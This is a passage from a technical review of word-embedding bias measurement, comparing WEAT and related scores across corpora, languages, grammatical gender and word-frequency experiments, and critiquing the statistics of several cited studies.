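Scores on the racial tests stayed high on tweets, but they can correlate with racial attitudes and segregation in the opposite direction from what is expected. In *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022) measured anti-Black WEAT scores in tweets from 214 US metropolitan areas. They started with one word2vec model for all the areas, continued its training on 500,000 tweets from each area, and averaged five repetitions. The scores correlated significantly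 with five measures of racial attitudes and segregation, but three of the correlations ran in the unexpected direction.

When van Loon and colleagues controlled for how often Black names occurred relative to White names, none of the five relationships remained significant. The coefficient for scores on the Implicit Association Test fell from 0.23 to 0.06. They argue that positive words are more common than negative ones and that embeddings tend to group words of similar frequency, so rare names end up near unpleasant words. Any corpus in which African American names are rare could then score high on T3, regardless of its writers' attitudes toward African Americans. The agreement between Wikipedia, Common Crawl and Twitter on T3 to T5 may partly reflect this.

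### News, tweets and biomedical papers

Chaloner and Maldonado (2019), in *Measuring Gender Bias in Word Embeddings across Domains*, also found lower bias scores on tweets. They tested ready-made skip-gram vectors trained on Google News, 400 million tweets and biomedical papers from PubMed. Every test, including the one for career and family, used male and female terms such as *he* and *she* as attribute words.

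| Target words | Google News | Twitter | PubMed, 2-word window | PubMed, 30-word window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Career/family | 1.37 | 1.31 | −0.42* | 0.67* |
| Math/arts | 1.02 | 0.65* | −1.40* | −1.20* |
| Science/arts | 1.25 | 0.74* | −0.98* | −0.37* |
| Intelligence/appearance | 0.98 | 0.37* | 0.18* | 0.36* |
| Strength/weakness | 0.89 | 0.20* | 0.48* | 0.72 |

Chaloner and Maldonado had expected a lot of bias in both news and tweets. All five associations were significant in the news vectors, but only career/family was significant in the Twitter vectors. The Twitter vectors' lower scores for math and science agree with the GloVe results, although the algorithm and the tweets were different. At 13 or 14 tokens per tweet, this Twitter corpus would have had about 5 billion tokens, far fewer than the roughly 100 billion of Google News. The Twitter corpus was therefore probably the smaller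 one in this study and the larger one in the GloVe comparison, yet it scored lower on math and science both times. Corpus size is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap.

The Twitter vocabulary contains every test word, so missing words can't explain the Twitter result. Chaloner and Maldonado suggest that hashtags and unusual spellings such as *alwaaaaays* split a word's meaning across several vectors and weaken its associations. When they searched each embedding for its most gendered words, the Twitter lists contained many hashtags and misspellings. They did not merge the spellings and retrain the embedding, which would have tested the idea.

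They describe PubMed as the least biased corpus, but this depends on using a one-sided test. The p-value for math and arts with the two-word window is 0.9996, so almost no random split of the words gave a score as low as −1.40. In the PubMed text, arts words lie closer to male terms than math words do, and this association is stronger than the usual one between math and male terms in the news vectors. It may have little to do with math or the arts, because in biomedical writing *novel* usually means "new" and *calculus* often means a kidney stone or a deposit on the teeth.

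In the two PubMed columns, which use the same text and algorithm, widening the window from 2 to 30 words raised the career/family score by 1.09, whereas replacing news with tweets changed it by only 0.06.

Chaloner and Maldonado also trained fastText on GAP, a small set of Wikipedia passages with equal numbers of male and female pronouns. The resulting embeddings had the highest career/family score in the study, at 1.44, so balancing the pronouns did not remove that association. The other GAP scores are hard to interpret because the vocabulary has only 7,400 words. For example, six of the eight math words are missing, so the math/arts score of 1.04 uses only two math words.

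### Arabic Wikipedia, tweets and dialect

Lauscher, Glavaš and two colleagues then extended the comparison to Arabic. Lauscher, Takieddin and colleagues (2020), in *AraWEAT*, translated five of the tests with Google Translate and hired a native speaker to correct the lists. They left out the tests based on names, and T9 dropped out of the comparison of ready-made vectors because too few of its words were in the vocabularies. The ready-made vectors, all with 300 numbers, gave these effect sizes:

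| Vectors | T1 | T2 | T7 | T8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skip-gram, Wikipedia | 0.27* | 0.98 | 0.22* | 0.13* |
| Skip-gram, Twitter | 1.21 | 0.87 | 0.38* | −0.98* |
| CBOW, Wikipedia | 0.43* | 1.21 | 0.57* | −0.38* |
| CBOW, Twitter | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.41* | −0.49* |
| fastText, Modern Standard Arabic | 0.85 | 0.51* | −0.15* | 0.05* |
| fastText, Egyptian Arabic | 1.17 | 0.97 | 0.65* | 0.09* |

Lauscher and colleagues conclude that in Arabic, as in English, user-generated text does not on average encode more bias than Wikipedia. The averages are almost equal, at 0.40 for Wikipedia and 0.37 for Twitter with skip-gram, and 0.46 for both with CBOW. But this is because Twitter's much higher scores on flowers and insects offset its lower scores on science and arts. No gender score is significant in either corpus, so the Arabic results lend little support to the English finding.

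The skip-gram score of −0.98 on T8 is another strong association that a one-sided test counts as not significant, because it runs opposite to the direction tested, with science closer to women. With eight words per set, it would be significant if tested in that direction. Grammatical gender could contribute to the association, since many Arabic names of sciences are feminine.

The fastText vectors come from Wikipedia and web pages that a program had sorted by dialect. Egyptian Arabic scored higher than Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, on all four tests, and Lauscher and colleagues report more bias in the dialect. However, the significant scores are for flowers and instruments, which few people would consider social bias. The test words for both were also in Modern Standard Arabic. Lauscher and colleagues found few differences when they considered translating the words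 into Egyptian Arabic, but they note that Egyptian writers may use some of them less often.

### Vector length and corpus size in Arabic

The same study tested vector length directly, in skip-gram vectors from Arabic Wikipedia. Longer vectors showed less bias on T2 and T7, although Lauscher and colleagues had expected more. When the length rose from 100 numbers to 300, T2 fell from 0.91 to 0.66 and T7 from 0.66 to 0.13. A second pair of embeddings, which treats common phrases as single words, showed the same pattern on both tests. Lauscher and colleagues regard only the T2 difference as notable, presumably because no other score was significant. T8 in the second pair changed more, from −0.49 with the shorter vectors to 0.13 with the longer ones. If English behaves similarly, shorter vectors are unlikely to have caused the low T7 score on tweets.

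The paper tests the effect of corpus size using CBOW vectors of 300 numbers, trained on either 300,000 or 1 million sentences of Arabic news from individual years. The table gives the effect sizes for T7. The published row for the larger corpora has only seven values for eight years, so their placement here is inferred from the paper's statement that the results were significant in 2009, 2015 and 2017.

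| Year | 300,000 sentences | 1 million sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | −0.35* | – |
| 2008 | −0.33* | 0.08* |
| 2009 | −0.52* | 0.92 |
| 2010 | −0.45* | 0.32* |
| 2011 | 0.06* | 0.50* |
| 2015 | −0.02* | 0.97 |
| 2016 | 0.30* | 0.72* |
| 2017 | 0.16* | 0.95 |

The larger corpus scored higher in all seven years where the two can be compared, by 0.75 on average. Language, genre and algorithm were the same, so this is better evidence for an effect of corpus size than any comparison of Wikipedia with Twitter. The smaller corpora showed no significant gender association in any year.

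Lauscher and colleagues suggest that small corpora produce worse vectors. They measured quality by how well the vectors predict human ratings of sentence similarity, and the correlation was 0.33 to 0.38 for the smaller corpora and 0.37 to 0.44 for the larger ones. But quality doesn't explain the differences in bias between years. Among the larger corpora, the one from 2008 had the best vectors and the lowest bias score. The jump in bias from 0.08 in 2008 to 0.92 in 2009, followed by a fall to 0.32, looks more like noise than a change in Arabic journalism.

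The score also did not keep rising with more text. An embedding trained on all the years together had clearly better vectors, with a correlation of 0.52, but its T7 score was 0.56 and not significant, while the paper gives an average T7 score of 0.69 for the yearly embeddings. Stereotypes can still be detected in small corpora. Charlesworth et al. (2021), in *Gender Stereotypes in Natural Language*, found consistent gender stereotypes across about 65 million words of conversations, books, films and television.

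Lauscher and colleagues also report that "implicit" gender bias in Arabic news rose steadily over the decade. They used an algorithm to sort the math and arts words into two clusters and counted more accurate sorting as more bias. In the larger corpora, accuracy rose from 0.53 in 2008 to 0.72 in 2017. But the calculation includes no male or female words, so accuracy could rise just because the vectors separate math from arts better. The smaller corpora show no such trend, with 0.75 in 2007, 0.50 in 2010 and 0.75 in 2017.

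### Three collections of online debates

Spliethöver and Wachsmuth (2020), in *Argument from Old Man's View*, trained GloVe on three collections of online debates. The average score on seven WEAT tests was 0.26 for the Internet Argument Corpus, 0.44 for Reddit's ChangeMyView forum and 0.73 for the website debate.org, while ready-made Common Crawl vectors averaged 1.41. The scores don't simply follow the size of the collection, since the Internet Argument Corpus is the smallest and ChangeMyView the largest. Counting words in the text itself can help to show whether a low score comes from the writing or from the test.

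Spliethöver and Wachsmuth also counted how often the test words share a sentence. In ChangeMyView, male names shared a sentence with career words 865 times and with family words 1,229 times, so the career share was 41%. For female names it was 26%, a gap of 15 percentage points. The table lists these gaps beside the effect sizes. For T7 and T8, the gap is the difference between male and female terms in the share of math or science words.

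| Corpus | T6 gap | T6 effect | T7 gap | T7 effect | T8 gap | T8 effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet Argument Corpus | −2 | −0.34 | −1 | 0.40 | 12 | 0.63 |
| ChangeMyView | 15 | 1.32 | −1 | −0.31 | 7 | 0.46 |
| debate.org | 12 | 1.28 | 9 | 0.58 | 20 | 1.31 |

On T6 and T8, the corpora rank in the same order by gap and by effect size. The Internet Argument Corpus's low T6 score therefore reflects its text, in which career words make up about the same share for male and female names. On T7, that corpus and ChangeMyView have almost the same gap, but their effect sizes differ by 0.71, so the counts don't fully explain the effect sizes.

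The racial tests are based on much less text. In the Internet Argument Corpus, the African American names of T3 share a sentence with a pleasant word 5 times and with an unpleasant word 14 times. Across the three corpora, the European American names of T3 are on average about 55 times as common as the African American names. A few famous people can also account for most uses of a name. For example, *Sarah* often occurs with *Palin*, the American politician's surname, which associates a female name in T6 with party politics.

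To check stability, Spliethöver and Wachsmuth trained five more models on random splits of the text. Scores varied more for posts by female and Black users than for debate.org as a whole. Smaller groups of posts also gave contradictory results. For users under 23, the effect size was 0.44 on T4 and −1.12 on T5, although the two tests use the same names and differ only in their pleasant and unpleasant words. Spliethöver and Wachsmuth recommend the Internet Argument Corpus for reducing social bias but warn that it is the smallest of the three, and the Arabic news results lend some support to that warning.

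One score, for T10 among users aged 23 and over, was 2.005, above the supposed maximum of 2. Spliethöver and Wachsmuth suspect a rounding error in the software, but a more likely cause is that only one of the eight old people's names occurs in those posts. The limit is 2 only when the two target sets are the same size. In general it is 1/√(pq), where p and q are the two sets' shares of the target words, which gives 3.18 for one word against eight.

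## The same test in different languages

English word lists don't work on Turkish vectors, so every comparison between languages starts with translating the lists. Each translated word has its own frequency, its own double meanings and, in many languages, a grammatical gender, which is a class such as masculine or feminine that a noun belongs to regardless of what it refers to. A difference between two languages' scores can therefore come from the words on the lists as well as from the people who wrote the text.

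### XWEAT on seven Wikipedias

In 2019, Lauscher and Glavaš translated the WEAT lists into German, Spanish, Italian, Russian, Croatian and Turkish, and called the result XWEAT. They used machine translation and had native speakers correct the output. Where a translation shows a person's sex, as with German *Freund* and *Freundin* (a male and a female friend), the lists contain both forms, so that masculine forms alone could not inflate the gender scores. First names stayed in English. Most of the names in T3, T4, T5 and T10 are missing from the other languages' vocabularies, so they dropped those four tests and kept six. They could keep T6 because its names, such as *Paul* and *Lisa*, are common enough in all seven languages.

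The vectors are fastText vectors trained on the Wikipedia of each language. Asterisks mark effect sizes that are not significant at the 5% level.

| Test | English | German | Spanish | Italian | Croatian | Russian | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 Flowers/insects, pleasant/unpleasant | 1.67 | 1.36 | 1.47 | 1.28 | 1.45 | 1.28 | 1.21 |
| T2 Instruments/weapons, pleasant/unpleasant | 1.55 | 1.25 | 1.47 | 1.36 | 1.10 | 1.46 | 0.83 |
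| T6 Male/female names, career/family | 1.83 | 1.59 | 1.67 | 1.72 | 1.83 | 1.87 | 1.85 |
| T7 Math/arts, male/female | 1.30 | 0.46* | 1.47 | 1.00 | 0.72* | 0.59* | – |
| T8 Science/arts, male/female | 1.30 | 0.05* | 1.16 | 0.10* | 0.13* | 0.37* | – |
| T9 Mental/physical disease, temporary/permanent | 1.72 | 0.82* | 1.71 | 1.57 | −0.40* | 1.73 | 1.09* |
| Average of all six | 1.56 | 0.92 | 1.49 | 1.17 | 0.81 | 1.22 | – |
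| Average of T1, T2 and T6 | 1.68 | 1.40 | 1.54 | 1.45 | 1.46 | 1.54 | 1.30 |

The table leaves out two Turkish scores because the published column contains an error. Its six values average 0.97, but the paper gives the average as 0.88. A misprint is most likely in T7, which is strongly negative, or T8, which is far higher than in any other language.

### The low German average

Lauscher and Glavaš expected larger corpora to show more bias, and the two smallest Wikipedias, Turkish and Croatian, scored low. German also scored low, although its Wikipedia is the second largest. They therefore concluded that German texts are less biased than texts in the other languages.

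That conclusion depends on which tests go into the average. Over all six tests, German averages 0.92 and Croatian 0.81. Over the three tests that are significant in every language, Croatian is higher, at 1.46 to German's 1.40. The three-test average is also skewed, because it leaves out tests that showed no significant bias and so hides the absence of bias that Lauscher and Glavaš inferred.

The English and German averages differ by 0.64, and T7, T8 and T9 account for almost four-fifths of that gap. Most of the rest comes from the tests on flowers and musical instruments, which few people would say measure social bias. On names and careers (T6), German has the lowest score of the seven languages, but at 1.59 it is still far above the significance threshold. T6 also uses English names, and German articles that mention a *John* or an *Amy* are probably mostly about foreigners.

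The claim that German texts are less biased therefore rests mainly on the tests for math, science and disease. The disease test has only six words in each target set. The math and science tests compare nouns with male and female terms, so German grammar could affect their results.

### Bilingual vector spaces

The same paper contains a further piece of evidence about German. Software that works across languages often uses a bilingual vector space, in which *dog* and *Hund* have similar vectors. Two embeddings trained separately don't have this property, because the 300 numbers in one have no connection with the 300 numbers in the other. Lauscher and Glavaš aligned them with a dictionary of the 5,000 most frequent English words and their translations. If the rows of X hold the vectors of the dictionary words in one language, and the rows of Y hold those of their translations, the task is to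 find the matrix W that minimizes

‖XW − Y‖, where W must be orthogonal

The solution is W = UVᵀ, where UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of XᵀY. Because W is orthogonal, it only rotates or reflects the vectors. This leaves every cosine within a language unchanged, so the scores in the table above stay the same. The mapping also makes it possible to run a test with target words from one language and attribute words from another.

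Lauscher and Glavaš ran this test in both directions for all 21 pairs of languages. They report that the average bias generally lies between the averages of the two languages, so it can be roughly predicted from them. The mean of the two directions lies in that range for 16 of the 21 pairs, but only 17 or 18 of the 42 individual scores do, depending on which Turkish average is correct. The score is 0.79 with Spanish targets and German attributes, and 1.50 with German targets and Spanish attributes.

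The next table averages the published scores by the role that each language plays.

| Language | Both lists in this language | Targets in this language, attributes in the other six | Attributes in this language, targets in the other six |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.56 | 1.21 | 1.46 |
| German | 0.92 | 1.24 | 0.92 |
| Spanish | 1.49 | 1.13 | 1.39 |
| Italian | 1.17 | 0.91 | 1.38 |
| Croatian | 0.81 | 1.25 | 0.58 |
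| Russian | 1.22 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| Turkish | 0.88 or 0.97 | 1.01 | 1.01 |

German and Croatian, the two languages with low averages and a complete set of scores, score low only when they supply the attribute words. When they supply the target words, their scores are the highest. German targets with English attributes score 1.53, almost as high as English targets with English attributes. This suggests that something about the German attribute words, such as *Mann*, *Frau*, *er* and *sie*, weakens the score. If the cause were weaker stereotypes among German writers, German target words should score low with foreign attributes too. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the English attribute vectors also reflect associations in English text.

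### How grammatical gender enters the vectors

In many languages, articles, adjectives and other words change form to match a noun's gender, which linguists call agreement. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) illustrates this with German and Polish. In German, a small dog is *ein kleiner Hund* and a small cat is *eine kleine Katze*. The pronoun for a feminine noun, even the word for a lamp, is *sie*, which also means "she". Feminine nouns therefore share many neighboring words with *Frau* ("woman") and *Schwester* ("sister"), which makes their vectors more similar. fastText also uses spelling, which can add to the effect because words like Italian *matematica* ("mathematics") and *sorella* ("sister") both end in *a*.

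Grammatical gender can hide a stereotype. Nearly all the usual German translations of the math words in T7 are feminine, including *Mathematik*, *Algebra*, *Geometrie* and *Addition*. Among the arts words, *Tanz* (dance) and *Roman* (novel) are masculine and *Drama* is neuter. Grammar pulls math toward the female terms and some of the arts toward the male ones, which is the opposite of the association the test is meant to detect. The same is true of T8, where *Wissenschaft*, *Physik*, *Chemie* and *Astronomie* are all feminine. Including both forms of a word, as XWEAT does for *Freund* and *Freundin*, does not help here because *Physik* has only one form.

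Dutch is a good comparison with German because the two are closely related, but Dutch sorts its nouns into common and neuter, so its word for math is not marked as feminine. Chávez Mulsa and Spanakis (2020), in *Evaluating Bias In Dutch Word Embeddings*, measured 1.48 on T7 and 1.15 on T8 in Dutch fastText vectors, against 0.46 and 0.05 for German. The training text was different, so grammar may not explain the whole gap. Spanish also shows that grammar is not the only factor. *Ciencia*, *física* and *química* are feminine, like their Italian counterparts, yet Spanish scored 1.16 on T8 and Italian 0.10.

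Grammatical gender can also look like a stereotype. The moon is masculine in German (*der Mond*) and feminine in Spanish (*la luna*), and the sun is the other way round. A test of moon and sun against male and female terms would tend to associate the moon with male terms in German and with female terms in Spanish. *Grammatical gender associations outweigh topical gender bias in crosslinguistic word embeddings* (2020) used pairs like this one, for which meaning alone should shift the result in the same direction in both languages, while grammar shifts it in opposite directions.

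The study found that this grammatical effect was stronger than the career and family association, averaging over ten CBOW embeddings for each language and version of the text. One version was lemmatized, meaning software had replaced every word with its dictionary form. *Kleiner* and *kleine* both become *klein*, so most of the agreement disappears before training starts.

*How does Grammatical Gender Affect Noun Representations in Gender-Marking Languages?* (2019) used English as a control instead. The experiment translates pairs of inanimate nouns from a standard word-similarity list into German and Italian, then compares the average similarity of pairs that share a gender with that of pairs that don't. The English pairs, grouped the same way, show how much of the difference comes from meaning. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) cites this work and treats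 it as well established that nouns of the same gender lie closer together.

A "male" score for the German word *Schlüssel* (key), which is grammatically masculine, probably reflects grammar rather than a belief that keys are manly. A well-known psychological experiment suggested that a noun's gender does affect how people think of the object, because German speakers described keys with more stereotypically masculine adjectives than Spanish speakers, whose word for key is feminine. Later attempts to replicate it failed. Kann (2019), in *Grammatical Gender, Neo-Whorfianism, and Word Embeddings*, ran a computational version in nine languages and found evidence against the idea. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* adds that a noun's meaning may influence both its gender and the adjectives used with it, which could explain a link between the two.

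### Corrections for grammar

The simplest correction is to balance the masculine and feminine words in the lists. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* calls the Spanish XWEAT results misleading because the lists contain unequal numbers of each. Its rebuilt Spanish lists include both *científico* and *científica* ("scientific") and also balance the pleasant and unpleasant words. Adjectives are easy to balance because they have both forms, but nouns like *física* are harder because the only option is to choose different nouns.

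*Examining Gender Bias in Languages with Grammatical Gender* (2019) works on the vectors instead. The difference between *mujer* (woman) and *hombre* (man) mixes two signals, since *mujer* refers to a woman and is also grammatically feminine. The study therefore computes two directions in the vector space, one for meaning and one for grammar. The grammatical signal is strong enough for a classifier to predict a noun's gender with an accuracy of 0.92 in Spanish and 0.83 in French. If d is the direction from the word pairs and g is the grammatical direction, scaled to length 1, subtraction removes the overlap:

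d − (d · g) g

The remaining part of each word's vector is at right angles to the grammatical gender direction. *Física* therefore no longer counts as female just because it is a feminine noun, to the extent that a single direction captures the grammar. The correction could also remove some real bias, because if feminine nouns happen to name more stereotypically female things, the grammatical direction contains part of the stereotype.

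Many languages have a masculine and a feminine form for each job, so researchers must also decide how to combine the two forms' scores. Chen, Mahoney and colleagues (2021), in *Gender Bias and Under-Representation in Natural Language Processing Across Human Languages*, trained word2vec on nine Wikipedias and scored 32 words, nearly all of them occupations, on a gender direction where positive values mean female. In German, *Wissenschaftler* (a male scientist, or a scientist of unstated sex) scored −0.06 and *Wissenschaftlerin* scored 0.32. The plain average is 0.13, which makes science look female. The masculine form is much more common, with 32,467 occurrences against 1,354, and weighting the average by these counts gives −0.04, which makes science look slightly male.

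Chen and colleagues recommend the weighted average because it made the patterns in gendered languages resemble those in English and Farsi. That is a weak reason if the aim is to find out whether languages differ. The choice also changed the overall score for the Spanish corpus, which was male with the plain average and female with the weighted one. XWEAT gives the two forms equal weight, which Chen and colleagues found to overestimate female bias in many cases.

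### Pronouns and names that don't translate

The word pairs that define the gender direction are difficult to translate. Chen and colleagues started with ten English pairs and dropped six. *She* and *he* are the same word in Farsi, and German *sie* can mean "she", "they" or the polite "you". French and Spanish possessives match the thing owned, so they don't show whether the owner is a man or a woman. *Mary* and *John* have no obvious equivalents. The team then added three pairs, including *wife* and *husband*, for a total of seven.

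Even some of these words leaned toward the wrong gender. *Husband* came out female in every language where it occurred, perhaps because texts often mention husbands in connection with their wives. German *Junge* (boy) also leaned female. The word is also a surname and a form of the adjective "young", and the software had removed the capital letter that would have helped to separate the noun from the adjective. In Chinese, *father* and *son* leaned female. Chen and colleagues traced this to the calculation, which uses the direction along which the word pairs vary most. In Chinese, the pairs varied hardly more along this direction than along the next one, so it may not have represented gender. Only two of the 32 words occurred in the Wolof Wikipedia, which has 1,422 articles.

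The Dutch results show how much the choice of names matters. Chávez Mulsa and Spanakis tested six sets of word vectors with the original English names and then with popular Dutch names. They also repeated the math test with Dutch names in place of male and female terms. COW and Sonar are Dutch text collections. Asterisks again mark results that are not significant.

| Vectors | Career/family, English names | Career/family, Dutch names | Math/arts, male/female terms | Math/arts, Dutch names |
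|---|---|---|---|---|
| fastText | 1.53 | 0.92 | 1.48 | 0.27* |
| COW, small | 1.87 | 1.42 | 1.76 | 0.41* |
| COW, large | 1.77 | 1.67 | 1.71 | 0.38* |
| Sonar, 160 numbers | 0.73* | 1.24 | 1.45 | 0.53* |
| Sonar, 320 numbers | 0.53* | 1.09 | 1.17 | 0.45* |
| word2vec (NLPL) | 1.75 | 1.42 | 1.44 | 0.54* |

On the career and family test, the average score over the six sets of vectors is similar with English names (1.36) and Dutch ones (1.29), but the ranking changes a good deal. An auditor using English names would pick the Sonar vectors, the only ones without significant bias. With Dutch names, the Sonar vectors have significant bias, and fastText has the lowest score.

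The math association was significant in all six sets with words such as *man* and *vrouw*, and in none with names. Ambiguous pronouns could contribute to this difference. Dutch *zijn* means both "his" and "to be", *haar* means both "her" and "hair", and *zij* means both "she" and "they". Chávez Mulsa and Spanakis advise against using *zij*, though the word list in their appendix still contains it. But the pronouns can't be the whole explanation, because the science test uses them too, and it was significant in five of the six sets whether it used these words or Dutch names.

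*Bias at a Second Glance* (Wambsganss, Swamy and colleagues, 2022) used German versions of the tests, replacing the European American and African American names with native and foreign ones. GloVe vectors trained on 9,165 reviews that university students wrote of each other's business plans gave −0.75 for career and family, with women's names closer to career, the reverse of the usual association. The vocabulary lacked the words needed for the other eight tests. The reversal is poor evidence about the students' attitudes, because target and attribute words from any of the nine tests appeared in the same sentence only six times in the whole corpus. For the reviews from 2017 to 2019, the score was −0.91 overall, but 0.39 for male authors and 0 for female authors. The overall score could hardly be more extreme than the scores for both groups unless the scores were very noisy.

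### WEATHub and tests with local words

*Global Voices, Local Biases* (Mukherjee, Raj and colleagues, 2023) extended the six XWEAT tests to 24 languages, including Bengali, Thai, Tagalog and two forms of Kurdish. Native speakers corrected the translations and added five words of their own to each category, such as chamomile and rose hip for flowers in Danish. The dataset, WEATHub, also has new tests on disability, sexuality, education and immigration. Unlike many earlier studies, the paper treats a p-value above 0.95 as a significant association in the reverse direction.

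They recommend human translations because these more often gave larger effects than Google Translate. But a larger effect doesn't prove that a translation is better. In German, however, gender bias was significant with machine translation but not with the human translations, once these included the gendered forms and the local words. If the human translations are more accurate, they support the low German scores in XWEAT, though both lists still contain nouns whose gender could hide an association.

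WEATHub also covers contextual models such as BERT, which give a word a different vector in each sentence. These models compute vectors in several layers and often split a word into pieces, so the researcher has to choose which layer to use and how to combine the pieces. The measured bias can vary widely with the method, even for one word list in one language. For math and arts in Tagalog, nine ways of extracting vectors gave effect sizes from −0.65 to 0.84, and fastText gave 0.80. Chinese and Japanese consistently had positive scores with methods that used BERT's inner layers, but mixed or negative ones with fastText.

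The choice of model affected even the tests with flowers and instruments. In Turkish, DistilmBERT, a model trained on 104 languages, scored 0.08 on T1 and −0.16 on T2. A BERT model trained only on Turkish scored 0.69 and 0.53, and the fastText vectors in XWEAT scored 1.21 and 0.83. A low gender score from DistilmBERT in Turkish would be weak evidence of low bias, since the model also fails to associate instruments with pleasant words more strongly than it does weapons.

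In Thai, DistilmBERT associated flowers with pleasant words (1.06), while a Thai BERT model associated insects with pleasant words (−0.63). Mukherjee and colleagues prefer the Thai model's result because many Thais eat insects. But the Thai speaker they consulted described this as common and didn't connect it with liking or disliking insects. The Thai model's result may reflect Thai culture, or its vectors may just be unsuitable for WEAT.

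For India, the researchers wrote tests on caste, religion and surnames, following an earlier study of Hindi. DistilmBERT gave an effect size of 1.41 for Hindi adjectives and surnames that suggest a person's religion. In the other six languages they examined, including Bengali, Urdu and Indian English, most of these tests gave no significant result with either fastText or BERT. A word list written for one Indian language can therefore fail to detect bias in another.

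### Translated stereotype benchmarks

Benchmarks made of whole sentences have the same problem. StereoSet, an English benchmark written in the United States, gives a language model a stereotypical, an anti-stereotypical and an unrelated way to complete a text. It measures the model's preferences, not the distances between vectors. A model that favors the stereotype in 50% of cases counts as unbiased. In *How Different Is Stereotypical Bias Across Languages?*, Öztürk, Nedelchev and colleagues (2023) machine-translated StereoSet into German, French, Spanish and Turkish.

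The English models were the most biased, and the Turkish ones were among the least. English BERT preferred the stereotype in 59.5% of cases and Turkish BERT in 52.5%. Öztürk and colleagues suspect that the items test mainly Western stereotypes, which would make a Turkish model look fair because the test leaves out Turkish ones. Translation also caused grammatical problems, worst in French, where the form of the surrounding words sometimes favored one answer.

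The benchmark checks whether a model understands the language by measuring how often it prefers a meaningful completion to the unrelated one. French BERT did so in only 55.6% of cases, where random guessing would give 50%. Its low stereotype score of 45.6%, an apparent bias against stereotypes, is therefore weak evidence about its fairness.

The EU recruitment project mentioned earlier instead draws on interviews, surveys and workshops in the partner countries to find out which stereotypes matter there. It covers German, Dutch, Icelandic, Norwegian, Turkish and Italian. For one of the project's tests on BERT models, Puttick and colleagues use bare pairs of words rather than full sentences, because correct sentences are too hard to generate from templates in languages with complex grammar. The word pairs avoid agreement errors but are unlike most of the text the model was trained on.

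## Experiments that alter the training text

Wikipedia and Twitter differ in many ways, so comparing embeddings trained on them can't show which difference causes a gap in bias scores. Researchers can isolate a cause by changing one corpus in a known way and training the same algorithm on it again. The main experiments of this kind changed how often words occur or which documents the corpus contains. Either change can reverse the sign of a bias score.

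### Gender scores in shuffled text

Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2022), in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, began with a link between word frequency and measured gender bias in released word vectors. They scored each word by its average cosine similarity with eight female words, such as *she* and *daughter*, minus its average cosine similarity with eight male words, such as *he* and *son*. In GloVe, the 3,000 or so most frequent words leaned male on average and rarer words leaned female. In skip-gram, the 100 most frequent words leaned male and less frequent words leaned slightly female. Frequent words also leaned male in embeddings that the team trained on English Wikipedia.

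Frequent words might lean toward men because they really do occur in more male contexts. Caliskan, Ajay and colleagues (2022), in *Gender Bias in Word Embeddings*, found that 77% of the 1,000 most frequent words lean toward men and took this as direct evidence of a masculine default in everyday English. Valentini and colleagues tested whether frequency alone could produce such a lean by shuffling all the words of Wikipedia into random order, which keeps each word's frequency but removes any real association with men or women. They trained embeddings on each of five shuffled copies and averaged the scores.

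Frequent words still leaned male after the shuffling. In both algorithms the lean grew with frequency and was large from about 10,000 occurrences upward. Rare words leaned female in GloVe and slightly male in skip-gram. A word can therefore score as male without appearing in male contexts more than other words do. The 77% figure may still partly reflect a real masculine default, but a comparison with shuffled text is needed to show how many of those 1,000 words lean male through frequency alone.

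Valentini and colleagues suggest that the scores reflect the higher frequency of the male words. In their copy of Wikipedia, *he* occurs 11.8 million times and *she* 3.5 million times, and the eight male words together are about three times as common as the eight female ones. They regard this imbalance as a bias in its own right, but anyone can measure it by counting words, and a score for stereotyped contexts should not depend on it.

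### A different pattern in each algorithm

*Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, a follow-up by Valentini and three colleagues, examines similarity in general and adds fastText. They sorted the vocabulary into frequency bands and averaged the cosines of 500 random word pairs for each combination of bands. On shuffled text, where the averages would be about equal if frequency had no effect, all three algorithms gave high similarities between words with roughly 10,000 or more occurrences. For other combinations, the similarities fell off differently in each algorithm.

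In skip-gram, rare words had low similarity even to each other. In GloVe trained on the original text, words of similar frequency were fairly similar to each other, whether common or rare, but very common words had little similarity to very rare ones. fastText did not show this similarity between words of like frequency. Euclidean distance gave the same overall result, so the choice of cosine doesn't explain it.

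The training targets of skip-gram, log(n/m), suggest why its frequent words end up together. As before, n counts a pair's occurrences in the text and m its occurrences as noise. Take a word with f occurrences and 20 neighbor positions around each. In shuffled text,

n ≈ 20f · p(c) and m ≈ 20f · k · q(c)

Here p(c) is the neighboring word's share of the text, k is the number of noise words per pair, and q(c) is the neighbor's chance of serving as noise. The term 20f cancels:

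log(n/m) ≈ log p(c) − log k − log q(c)

The target no longer depends on the first word, so all words have the same targets. Words that occur often enough to approach those targets get similar vectors. A rare word has only a few random neighbors, so chance gives its vector a different direction.

In GloVe, the vectors of rare words may end up close together because the algorithm ignores pairs of words that never occur together. The shuffled corpus has 1.2 billion words. A word with 100 occurrences has 2,000 neighbor positions in it, and a word with 1,000 occurrences would appear in those positions 0.0017 times on average. Most such pairs therefore never occur together, but a pair that does so once has occurred about 600 times as often as its frequencies predict, so GloVe fits it as a strong association. This explanation follows from GloVe's formula, but the study did not test it.

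### Making *he* rarer

Shuffling destroys all meaning, so the follow-up also includes an experiment on ordinary text. The researchers scored each word by its cosine similarity with *she* minus its cosine similarity with *he*. They deleted random sentences containing *he* to reduce its occurrences from 11.8 million to 1 million, then 100,000, then 10,000, and trained new embeddings at each level. Occurrences of *she* fell only from 3.5 million to 3.3 million.

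They repeated the experiment for ethnicity and affluence, also duplicating sentences to raise the frequency of one word. They took the words to be scored from the Glasgow Norms, a list of about 5,500 English words that people had rated on several scales, including how masculine or feminine each word seems.

| Contrast | Word kept nearly constant | Word changed | New frequencies | Words scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
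| Gender | *she* (3.5 million) | *he* (11.8 million) | 1 million, 100,000, 10,000 | 4,384 |
| Ethnicity | *african* (234,000) | *european* (380,000) | 1 million, 100,000, 10,000 | 4,641 |
| Affluence | *rich* (89,000) | *poor* (162,000) | 1 million, 100,000, 10,000 | 4,617 |

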